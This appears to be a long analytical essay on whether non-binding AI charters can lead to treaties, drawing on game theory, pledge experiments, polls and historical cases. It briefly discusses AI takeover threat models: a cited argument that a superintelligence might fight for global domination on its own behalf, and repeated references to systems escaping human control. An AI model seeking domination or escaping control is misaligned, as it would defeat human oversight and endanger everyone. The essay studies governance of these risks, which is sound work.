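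By the opinion's standard, customary law on AI would be hard to establish. A charter signed by private persons is neither state practice nor evidence of what states believe. A General Assembly resolution would count for more, but its weight would be reduced if the leading AI powers voted against it or abstained. A government that endorses an expressly non-binding declaration is on record as not regarding its content as law. Practice is also hard to show. If no state lets a machine decide on a nuclear launch, the reason may be prudence rather than a sense of legal duty, and other states cannot observe restraint in secret military research. Custom might in time support a simple prohibition, but it cannot set a compute threshold or create an inspectorate.

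### Soft law as a substitute

One argument against charters is that they can reduce the political pressure for a treaty. If voters and scientists want their government to act on a danger, and endorsing non-binding principles satisfies enough of them, the government has less reason to accept legal duties. The diplomats who negotiated the principles may then spend their time promoting and revising them, and governments may never set up a forum to negotiate the treaty.

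The argument that declarations can stop treaties is plausible but hard to prove, because the causation can run the other way. In work on trade, environmental and social standards quoted by Shaffer and Pollack, John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock found strong support for the view that soft law is a "second-best substitute", which governments create when negotiations on hard law have failed. If so, there would be many declarations without treaties even if no declaration had ever stopped a treaty. Better evidence would be a case in which governments were ready to negotiate and lost interest once they had their declaration. Endorsing a declaration can also increase the pressure on a government, since campaigners can use its own words against it.

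Defenders of soft law reply more simply that a weak text may be all that anyone can get. They can also cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness. A state complies when its conduct matches the rule, even if it would have acted the same way without it. A rule is effective when it changes what states do. An ambitious declaration that governments half observe may therefore achieve more than a treaty that they observe fully because it requires nothing new. Abbott and Snidal likewise think that soft law is often preferable in its own right, not only as a step toward harder law.

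I would be wrong to treat these two positions as contradicting each other everywhere.

The reply to the substitution argument holds unless a treaty is available. For AI, the dispute is therefore largely about whether the leading states would negotiate a treaty now if nobody offered them a charter, and there is little sign that they would.

### Soft law as a weapon

Shaffer and Pollack mainly criticize earlier scholars for treating hard and soft law as alternatives or complements and overlooking how states use one to undermine the other. When powerful states agree on a policy, soft and hard law tend to build on each other, as in the pathways. When they disagree, especially about who gains and who bears the burdens, each state promotes texts in the forum that suits it to weaken its rivals' texts. Soft-law forums then lose their informality, and hard-law rules become less certain.

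Shaffer and Pollack draw their examples mainly from disputes between the United States and the European Union. In a dispute over film and television trade, European governments backed two declarations on cultural diversity and then a UNESCO convention, largely to counter the rules of the World Trade Organization. The convention passed in 2005 with only the United States and Israel opposed. This staged approach produced a formally binding treaty over a great power's objections, but Shaffer and Pollack find no real obligations in it and no binding way to settle disputes.

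They also suspect that the optimistic literature suffers from selection bias, because it draws too many of its examples from fields where the United States and Europe already had few differences. In AI, the most important pair is the United States and China. A charter is most likely to help where those two already want much the same thing, such as human control over nuclear launches. Where they want different things, each can sponsor its own principles, and a third text from Normandy or Rome will not settle which set negotiators should start from.

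### Two games of restraint

Game theory makes the disagreement more precise. In the game below, two states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain a dangerous kind of AI or race ahead with it. Neither can see the other's choice in time to respond. Each cell lists the outcome's value to A first and to B second. The numbers are only illustrative.

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains too.

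| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best by doing what it expects B to do, since restraint earns A 4 rather than 3 if B shows restraint, and racing earns it 2 rather than 1 if B races. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. If A assigns probability *p* to B showing restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. A public charter that raised each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 40 to 60 per cent would move both from racing to restraint, even without penalties for racing. The charter has to be public because A also needs to know that B has grown more confident.

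The result depends on how bad it is to be the only one who holds back. If that outcome were worth −5 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that B would hold back, and few charters inspire that much trust. Even a state that secretly means to race gains if the other holds back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2, so it would sign the charter too. A signature is therefore weak evidence of intentions. An act that a racer would avoid, such as opening a laboratory to visitors, is much stronger evidence.

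In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race while the other restrains.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they showed restraint. A charter cannot help, because A would still do better by racing even if it were certain that B would show restraint.

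Verification and penalties can make racing less attractive than restraint. Suppose inspectors detect racing with probability *q* and a state they catch loses *F*. Restraint becomes more attractive once the expected penalty, *q* × *F*, exceeds the gain from cheating, which is 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than twice that gain. If the penalty applies only to a state that races while the other restrains, joint racing remains stable and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. A charter backed by inspections might then be useful again.

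Repeating the choice can partly serve the same purpose. If the two states face it every year, each can threaten to race permanently once it catches the other racing. With these numbers, the threat is enough to deter racing if each state values each round at least half as much as the one before. But A must still be able to detect a breach, and the threat is empty if a single successful race settles the contest for good.

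### Which game describes extreme AI risk?

Writers on AI governance often assume a prisoner's dilemma. *Global, selective, or both?* describes competition over AI this way, with autonomous weapons as its most prominent example. A US national security commission argued that the country could not give them up unless its enemies did too. If one state starts developing them, others have an incentive to follow, so only a global agreement would help.

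The commission's argument does not settle the matter, because it concerns an enemy that is racing, and racing is the best response to that in both tables. The games differ in what a state would do if it knew that the other was holding back. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* treats the same competition as a security dilemma, in which one side's preparations frighten the other into matching them. It recommends that governments avoid talk of an "arms race" or a decisive advantage and exchange information about their capabilities and intentions. These measures make most sense if fear drives the race, as in the assurance game, and would do little to restrain a government that wanted to dominate.

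The answer also depends on how dangerous governments believe racing is. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, racing by one side or both has a probability *r* of ending in a catastrophe worth −16 to everyone. Racing alone is now worth 4(1 − *r*) − 16*r*, or 4 − 20*r*, which falls below 3, the value of joint restraint, when *r* exceeds 5 per cent. Racing is still the better reply to racing, so above 5 per cent the dilemma becomes an assurance game. The 5 per cent threshold depends on the invented payoffs. More generally, two governments with identical ambitions can be in different games if only one takes the danger seriously. Joint restraint is then unstable, because the less worried government will race.

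The assurance game best describes risks that would harm even the state that won the race. Irreversible loss of control is the clearest case, provided leaders believe the risk is real. AI help for terrorists who want to make a pathogen is another, since few governments would gain from it. The prisoner's dilemma fits better where a state expects to keep control of its system and to benefit from being the only one that has it, as with offensive cyber tools and many autonomous weapons. The Normandy Charter covers both kinds of risk with the same kind of clause. For loss of control, scientific evidence that changed governments' estimate of the danger might do more to encourage restraint than any wording.

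Shaffer and Pollack think legal scholars use the prisoner's dilemma far too readily, and cite a database search by Richard McAdams that found more than 3,000 law articles referring to it and only 121 referring to the assurance game. They would also object that both tables leave out disputes over the terms of cooperation. Two states may prefer some agreement to none, but each may want its own version. A freeze on the largest models, for example, would preserve the leader's advantage, so the state in second place might insist on a limit that lets it catch up first. A charter that states only general principles postpones that dispute until the treaty talks.

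### Would states conform anyway?

Elias Carayannis and John Draper are more hopeful. In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), they warn that if an artificial superintelligence, an AI more capable than people, arrives while war is still normal, a state might use it to fight for global domination, or the system might do so for itself. As a remedy, they propose a treaty against war in general.

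The argument that states would join a peace treaty rests on a theory called conforming instrumentalism. Draper (2020), in the preprint *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, takes the theory from the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who studied declassified American and British records on the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Mantilla found that officials calculated national advantage but also showed pervasive concern for their countries' standing. American officials considered public opinion, and British officials thought that a civilised state ought to lead. Both governments joined despite doubts about some provisions. Draper infers that major powers, even if they are not pacifist, could accept a peace treaty for similarly mixed motives.

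His treaty would have a main text committing its parties to lasting peace, and five optional protocols. A state would have to accept at least one of the protocols, which cover existential warfare (nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber, including war enhanced by a superintelligence), conventional war between states, declarations of war, and negotiated ends to existing international and internal conflicts. The treaty would take effect after forty ratifications.

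The evidence from 1949 does not fully support Draper's argument. It concerns why two states joined a treaty, and he acknowledges that joining and complying are separate decisions. Mantilla's records show mostly self-interested calculation on the most challenging provisions, which matter most here. The Geneva Conventions also regulate how states fight and do not require them to give up a weapon that might decide the war.

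The design makes joining so easy that it reveals little about a state's commitment. A state could accept only the protocol on declarations of war, which would require almost no change in its conduct because, as Draper points out, states now rarely declare war. He describes the main text as largely symbolic and unenforceable. For the protocols on existential and conventional war, he relies on sanctions and then on armed action through the United Nations. The United States, China and Russia, whose military AI worries him most, can each veto such action in the Security Council.

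In the prisoner's dilemma above, the wish to conform works like a penalty for racing. It can produce restraint if a government would lose more from disapproval than it would gain by racing, and if others find out. That may be enough to uphold a modest duty whose breaches are easy to see. Draper concedes that his treaty might not prevent a war enabled by superintelligence, but expects universal condemnation once others detect it. A state that had just won lasting military supremacy could probably withstand that condemnation.

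Finally, he claims that a superintelligence would itself treat the treaty as a check, because it would recognise peace as part of what humanity wants, or fear disgrace for the state that owns it. The records from 1949 cannot support this, because they show the behaviour of officials who cared what their peers thought of them. Whether a machine would care depends on how its developers built it.

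## Experiments and surveys on pledges without legal force

In an assurance game, each side holds back if it is confident enough that the other will too. A non-binding text might provide that confidence. Experimenters can test this by letting only some groups exchange promises. The games closest to the problem of extreme risk are threshold public-goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common fund. If the fund misses a target, the players risk losing much of what they kept.

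### Promises when the target is known

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports on such a game with 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played anonymously in groups of six. Each started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a "climate account" in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept the rest of their money. If it held less, they had a 50 per cent chance of losing that money too.

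A computer fixed the payments in the first three rounds. In half of the forty groups, all six players paid the same amount. In the other half, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, so these groups had richer and poorer members when players began choosing their own payments. In half the groups of each kind, players could announce how much they meant to pay, after the third round and again after the seventh. Everyone knew that the announcements were not binding.

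This is close to an assurance game. In the equal groups, players who all paid €2 a round were certain to finish with €20 each. If they all stopped paying after the third round, each would finish with €17 on average. In either case, no player could gain by being the only one to act differently.

Seven of the ten equal groups with announcements reached the target, compared with five of the ten without. Among the unequal groups, six of ten succeeded with announcements and two of ten without. The samples are too small to justify Tavoni and colleagues' description of the improvement as dramatic. Across both kinds of group, 13 of 20 succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

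There is better evidence that players meant what they announced. For the last three rounds, the unequal groups pledged €32.6 on average and paid €31.8, while the equal groups pledged €29.6 and paid €30. Early payments by the rich also mattered. In the first free round, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. If states behave similarly, a charter will do little until the countries ahead in AI make a visible concession.

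The players must also think the danger is likely. Tavoni and colleagues describe an earlier version of the game, run by Manfred Milinski and others, in which players made no announcements. Half the groups reached the target when failure meant a 90 per cent chance of losing their money, one in ten did so when the chance was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent. At 10 per cent the players were right not to pay, because gambling had the higher expected return. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely would likewise have little reason to pay to avoid one, even if it had signed a pledge.

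### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all of these games, the players knew that €120 would keep them safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players do not know how much is enough. They put 400 Magdeburg students into groups of ten. Each student could buy and contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost a much larger sum.

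Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel set the number after they had contributed. The loss was likewise either fixed at €15 or set by the wheel between €10 and €20. In every group the players first proposed a collective target and pledged an individual amount, and neither was binding.

| Average per group, in chips | Known threshold, known loss | Known threshold, uncertain loss | Unknown threshold, known loss | Unknown threshold, uncertain loss |
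|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposed target** | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| **Total pledged** | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| **Total contributed** | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| **Groups that avoided the loss** | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain, but not when only the size of the loss was. Players who faced an uncertain threshold nevertheless proposed and pledged more than the others. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least what they had pledged. When it was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged if the size of the loss was known, and 75 per cent did so if the loss was uncertain too.

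A single player's incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the nine other players give 15 chips each. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and earn back €0.75. Withholding them saves €5.25 but causes a loss of €15, so the player contributes. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has reached 100. One more expensive chip costs €1. It lowers the chance of a €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player, and it earns the usual €0.05. The chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who buys it, so nobody has a selfish reason to buy it and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

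In the experiment, people kept their pledges when each knew that a shortfall would bring disaster on everyone, including the person who fell short. The experiment cannot show whether pledging helped, because every group could make pledges.

Cooperation can survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. With these payoffs, an expensive chip pays for itself if the range of possible thresholds shrinks from 100 chips to less than about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether such a dividing line exists in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it.

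For AI, the range of possible thresholds is wide, because nobody can say at what level of capability people would lose control of a system, or whether there is one such level. Regulators can set an administrative limit, as the European Union did with its compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but a company that trains a model slightly above it suffers nothing unless somebody penalises it. In the game, crossing the threshold automatically caused the loss, and fear of that loss made players keep their pledges. If governments behave like the students, they will set ambitious goals and make generous pledges under a charter on loss of control, and then do less than they pledged.

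In the game, generous players could make up for a mean one because only the total counted. AI is harder in this respect, because the restraint of other developers cannot make up for one who builds a system that escapes control. But the students got no warning before the wheel spun, whereas tests of successive AI models may reveal some dangerous abilities before they cause a disaster. Better tests could narrow the range, though they would have to narrow it a great deal.

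Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should change the incentives rather than rely on fear of the threshold. They suggest, for example, restricting trade with countries that stay outside an agreement. The import conditions that the Strategic Foresight Group proposes for AI systems work similarly, and on this evidence they are a more promising part of its compact than the list of shared dangers.

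### Reviewing the pledges

If people break pledges when the threshold is unknown, public criticism might make them more careful. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 relies partly on this idea, since countries set their own targets and then review one another's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a small version of this process with 195 students in groups of five.

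Each player had five cheap chips and fifteen expensive ones. The threshold was between 50 and 100 chips, and crossing it would cost every player €20. The players chose a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. Everyone could see all the figures. In three of the four conditions, the players also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

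Under every condition the average pledge was below the target, and the average contribution was below the pledge. Review raised pledges somewhat in all three conditions but did not clearly raise contributions in any of them. Review worked best when players knew that the grades would follow at the end. Contributions were then 19 per cent higher than without review, which cut the average probability of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. No group contributed all 100 chips, so none was certain to avoid the loss.

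Only 11 of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, enough for a better than even chance of escaping the loss. Six contributed 50 or fewer, which made the loss certain. The successful groups had pledged more, but many groups with high pledges also failed. One or two members who gave almost nothing in the first stage usually spoiled the outcome, because the others saw this and gave less in the second. Transparency can therefore reduce cooperation when members can see that someone is cheating but can do nothing about it.

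This matters for the clauses on reporting and evaluation in the AI appeals. Published reports would let outsiders see which governments and companies fall short of their promises. But the students saw every shortfall immediately and could grade those responsible, and the free riders among them still did not reliably contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found a similar pattern in another game on shared risks. Messages about mood and prospects helped cooperative players persist when their group fell behind, but did not sway genuine free riders.

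### How much to promise

A drafter also has to choose between a demanding promise and a modest one. Dannenberg (2016), in *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments*, compared agreements that asked for full cooperation with ones that asked only for a minimum contribution. When players could not punish one another, groups were more likely to form and keep the modest agreements, while the ambitious ones collapsed once some members broke them. When players could punish, the ambitious agreements worked better and led to very high cooperation.

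The Normandy Charter combines absolute prohibitions with no means of punishing violations, the combination that did badly. Its defenders could reply that a partial ban would not be enough for a system that might escape human control. That is a fair answer for the worst risks, but it is also an argument for penalties.

*Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) uses a game to test the Paris Agreement's rule that a country's commitments may not fall over time. On its own, the rule reduced cooperation, perhaps because a player who gives generously once cannot go back. Adding a binding minimum for everyone, set at the lowest level that any member proposed, improved the results. A treaty with a low binding minimum may therefore be more useful than its terms suggest, and a charter whose signatories can't weaken their promises could make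 them cautious from the start.

### From students to governments

The students in Tavoni's experiment earned an average of €17.23 for about an hour's play, and governments have far more at stake. Still, if groups that know the threshold succeed and otherwise identical groups that don't know it fail, the knowledge caused the difference. It is reasonable to expect the same incentive to affect governments, but not to expect 18 of 20 treaties with a clear threshold to succeed.

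Governments know who the other players are, deal with them for decades and can retaliate in trade or defence, which should make their promises more reliable than those of students who meet as strangers in a laboratory. But the minister who makes a promise may be out of office when it falls due. The students also saw every contribution immediately, whereas no state can see into another's military laboratories that easily. Dannenberg, in EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, accepted that real negotiations are more complex but held that "the basic incentive problem" is "the same".

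Long relationships may strengthen non-binding agreements less than one would hope. Dannenberg and Martinsson ran public-goods games with members of forest user groups in Ethiopia and Nepal, who had depended on one another for generations. Non-binding agreements had only a weak effect on cooperation there too.

Players in the Magdeburg experiments also could never go on to adopt a binding agreement, the step that matters most for the staged approach. The results therefore provide evidence about whether people keep promises without legal force, but little evidence about whether such promises make a treaty more or less likely.

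### Codes of ethics

Charters are also meant to influence the people who build AI. The closest test of whether they do used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and had access to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

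The students and professionals then all answered 11 vignettes, each of which described a dilemma and offered two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The dilemmas included collecting users' data, taking source code home and writing software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen's engineers did with diesel emissions. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among students or professionals. On the emissions question, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

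This is limited evidence against codes. With about fifty professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of those who saw the code and 50 per cent of the others picked the same answer, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered to the company, so the study compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no appeal at all. It also measured only what people said they would do. Among the earlier experiments in other fields that McNamara and colleagues review, several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect.

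News coverage may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. Nineteen of them recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the emissions question, and none of those nineteen would write the software. But they may already have been more conscientious than the others, since the study did not randomly assign who knew the story.

Swearing an oath may also work better than reading a text. In *Leveraging the Honor Code* (2016), people who swore a solemn oath of honesty before a public-goods game cooperated 33 per cent more. Their preferences had not changed, but they decided faster and spent less time working out how to profit from the others. Signing a charter in public is more like swearing an oath than reading a code. But the oath-takers played minutes after swearing, while a company's chief executive may sign a charter years before an engineer has to decide whether to release a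 model.

### What voters want

Opinion polls can matter at different steps toward a treaty. A government that fears its voters may endorse a text or ask for negotiations, and a parliament that must approve ratification may care even more about public opinion.

In the widest recent poll, the British research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France from 13 to 15 September 2026 for the news outlet Politico. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), respondents chose between a statement that AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause, and a statement that work on more powerful models should continue because of the great benefits expected from it. In each country, 45 to 51 per cent chose the pause and 31 to 40 per cent chose to continue.

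The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 48 per cent of respondents in the United States supported a pause and 31 per cent opposed it, with 22 per cent undecided. Support was higher on the left (58 per cent) than on the right (44 per cent).

American support looks much stronger when the question is different. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligent systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it.

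Much of the twenty-point gap between these polls probably comes from the wording. Public First contrasted the pause with a statement about the benefits of continuing. Data for Progress asked about a pause that would end when safeguards were in place. The two firms also sampled different groups, one adults and the other likely voters.

Other American polls from the same autumn had similar results, though support was broader for safety standards than for a halt. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of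 October that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

A negotiator should be careful with these figures. The questions are about a pause, national law or safety standards, and someone who wants any of these at home may still object to foreign inspectors. The six-country poll left out China, whose consent an AI treaty would need. Public First also did its fieldwork while warnings from AI researchers were in the news, and the concern such warnings raise can fade long before a treaty comes up for ratification.

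Support might weaken if voters thought restraint would let other countries get ahead. In the Politico poll, nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Some may want supremacy for its own sake, and others may only fear that a rival would keep going while their country stopped. A treaty that also bound China could win over the second group but not the first. Pollsters could separate the two by asking about restraint with and without verified Chinese participation.

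## Declarations by governments that became treaties

Unlike the students in Magdeburg, governments can turn their pledges into a binding agreement. The five best-known cases range from the laws of war in the nineteenth century to nuclear accidents in 1986. Because all five ended in treaties, they cannot be used to estimate how often the staged approach works. They do show what governments kept from the first text and what made them return to it. It is harder to tell whether the declaration helped cause the treaty or whether a shared interest produced both.

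### The laws of war, 1874 to 1899

In the summer of 1874, delegates from fifteen European states met in Brussels to discuss a Russian draft on the conduct of land warfare. They adopted it with minor changes, but some governments would not accept it as a binding convention and it was not ratified, according to an introduction to the text on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. The Brussels Declaration was meant to be a treaty, and nobody had planned it as a first step toward one. Small states such as Belgium expected to be invaded and did not want rules that gave an occupier rights over their citizens or left civilians who resisted without protection.

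Little happened for 24 years, except that a private institute of jurists revised the text in 1880. Then Tsar Nicholas II proposed a peace conference, and 26 states met at The Hague from 18 May to 29 July 1899, as UNIDIR's *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences* recounts. The Russian programme included revising the Brussels text. In ten weeks, the conference produced a convention on land warfare, which entered into force on 4 September 1900, according to the treaty record in *Laws and Customs of War on Land*.

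Much of the wording carried over, including the four conditions for protecting militias as lawful fighters: a responsible commander, a distinctive emblem, openly carried weapons and respect for the laws of war. The convention added a duty for governments to instruct their armies accordingly. The old dispute about resistance to an occupier also returned. Fyodor Martens, the Russian jurist behind the 1874 draft, avoided it with a paragraph in the preamble that keeps civilians and fighters under the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience in cases the rules do not cover. Diakonia's *Sources of International Humanitarian Law* explains that lawyers still rely on this paragraph, known as the Martens Clause, to interpret the law of armed conflict.

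The Tsar called the 1899 Hague conference mainly to limit spending on armaments, so the Brussels Declaration of 1874 cannot have caused it. The declaration did give delegates a text to work from when they agreed rules on the treatment of prisoners. They had no such text on armaments, and managed only a resolution that limits would be desirable. This suggests that a ready text helps, but rival powers also had much stronger reasons to refuse arms limits than to refuse rules on prisoners. The conference also banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, in a document that was binding although it was called a declaration. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915 and could argue that cylinders were not projectiles.

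### Human rights, 1948 to 1966

In 1947 the UN Commission on Human Rights decided to prepare the Universal Declaration of Human Rights alongside a treaty and measures to enforce the treaty. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 10 December 1948, with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. On the same day it asked the Commission to give priority to preparing the treaty.

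Even with that mandate, the treaty took 18 years. Governments disagreed about whether rights to work, health and education belonged in the same treaty as free speech and fair trials, and in 1952 the Assembly decided to write two treaties. A year later the United States announced that it would join neither, because many senators feared that such treaties would override domestic law. The Assembly adopted the two covenants on 16 December 1966. By then UN membership had grown from 58 to 122, and many of the new members were former colonies with their own reasons to want binding rules on equality and self-determination. Each covenant needed 35 ratifications, so neither took effect until early 1976.

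The covenant on civil and political rights repeats the declaration's ban on torture and on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment", and adds a ban on medical experiments without consent. It omits the rights to property and asylum, because the drafters could not agree on them. It also specifies when a government may restrict or suspend a right, and creates a committee to examine states' reports.

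The declaration supplied a list of rights and much of the language for the treaty, but it did not create the wish for one, since the same commission had planned both stages after the Second World War. The American senators objected to a treaty as such and would probably have done so without any declaration, so the 18-year gap is not strong evidence that declarations take the place of treaties.

How states voted on the declaration also poorly predicted whether they would ratify the covenants. The Soviet Union abstained in 1948 and ratified both in 1973, though it continued to jail dissidents. The United States voted in favour but ratified only one, in 1992.

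### Outer space, 1963 to 1967

The space treaty came much faster because the two leading powers had agreed first. In October 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the General Assembly unanimously called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. In December it adopted nine legal principles on the use of space, which American and Soviet diplomats had largely settled between themselves. The Soviet Union had wanted a treaty immediately, while the United States preferred to begin with a resolution. Both said they would respect the principles.

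The Assembly also recommended that states consider putting such principles into a treaty "in the future as appropriate". This was not a mandate to negotiate, and little happened until June 1966, when each power proposed its own draft. Negotiators agreed on a text within six months. States signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October. Mauduit's *Outer Space Law* treats that date as the emergence of a new branch of international law.

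The Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *International Space Law* (2025), copies much of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963). Both preambles open with the same phrase about "the great prospects opening up before mankind". The treaty also took from the declaration the ban on claiming territory in space, the liability for damage, the description of astronauts as "envoys of mankind", and the rule that a state is responsible for what its private companies do in space. That last rule would be a useful model for AI.

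The main additions concern weapons. Article IV turned the October appeal into a legal duty and also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. Article XII opens stations on the Moon to visits from other parties, on a reciprocal basis. No article provides for inspecting a satellite before launch or in orbit, although a weapon hidden there would have mattered much more in 1967 than one on the Moon. The treaty needed only five ratifications, but these had to include the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so neither superpower could be bound while the other stayed outside.

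The declaration became a treaty mostly because the American and Soviet governments shared an interest in it. Neither knew who would reach the Moon first, and neither saw much military use in orbiting warheads when it already had missiles. The Soviet Union did test a missile that would fly part of an orbit before descending, and the American government accepted that this did not breach the treaty. The declaration recorded a bargain the two powers had already made, which probably made the treaty quicker to write.

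The same UN committee later negotiated an agreement on the Moon and its resources, which neither superpower ever joined. The General Assembly adopted it in 1979 and it entered into force in 1984, according to a list by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. On AI, the nearest equivalent to the 1963 bargain came in 2024, when the United States and China told each other that humans should stay in control of nuclear launches.

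### Torture, 1975 to 1984

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration against Torture without a vote on 9 December 1975. Amnesty International had been campaigning against torture since 1972, and reports of torture in Chile after the 1973 coup had increased the pressure. In 1977 the Assembly asked the Commission on Human Rights to draft a convention in light of the declaration's principles. Sweden submitted a draft based on the declaration a few weeks later. The Assembly adopted the convention on 10 December 1984, and it entered into force on 26 June 1987, after twenty ratifications.

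The 1975 UN declaration against torture is the clearest example of a declaration followed by a mandate for negotiators to use it. In the 1984 Convention against Torture, they kept the core of the declaration's definition, which is severe physical or mental pain that officials inflict intentionally for purposes such as obtaining a confession. They also kept the rule that neither war nor any other emergency can justify torture. Governments might not have agreed to that rule easily if they had first discussed it as a binding duty.

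Negotiators spent most of the six years on matters the declaration had not settled. The convention requires a state to prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer found on its territory, wherever the crime took place. It also set up a committee that can investigate reports of systematic torture, but the Soviet Union and its allies resisted this, and the final text lets states opt out. The drafters of an AI charter should expect the same difficulty with enforcement, because a declaration that does not address it gives treaty negotiators little help.

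Sweden and the Netherlands had promoted both texts, and the same campaign had pushed for them, so the link between them is partly due to a common cause. But the declaration gave the campaigners a definition that no government had opposed, which they could build on. The treaty kept a weakness in that definition, the word "severe". The United States ratified the convention in 1994, and in 2002 government lawyers interpreted "severe" so narrowly that they could approve waterboarding. An adjective that helps a declaration pass may cause trouble once it is law, and this could happen with "extreme" and "reckless" in the AI appeals.

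### Nuclear accidents, 1984 to 1986

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had tried for decades to interest governments in agreements on nuclear emergencies. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, four Nordic states signed one with the agency in 1963, and the IAEA circulated model agreements for other states in 1967. Some neighbouring European states signed bilateral agreements from 1977 onwards, but there was still no worldwide treaty.

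In the early 1980s the IAEA asked government experts for better models. Its *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) covered help after an accident. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warnings to other countries, and American and Soviet experts helped write them. States could copy the provisions into agreements with their neighbours but did not have to.

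After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, although its own experts had helped draft the guidelines on reporting, as the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported. A Soviet minister said that officials had not understood the scale or realised that contamination would cross the border. The Soviet Union had broken no promise, because the guidelines were not binding, but they made no visible difference the first time they mattered. When a journalist asked whether the new treaty would have helped, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

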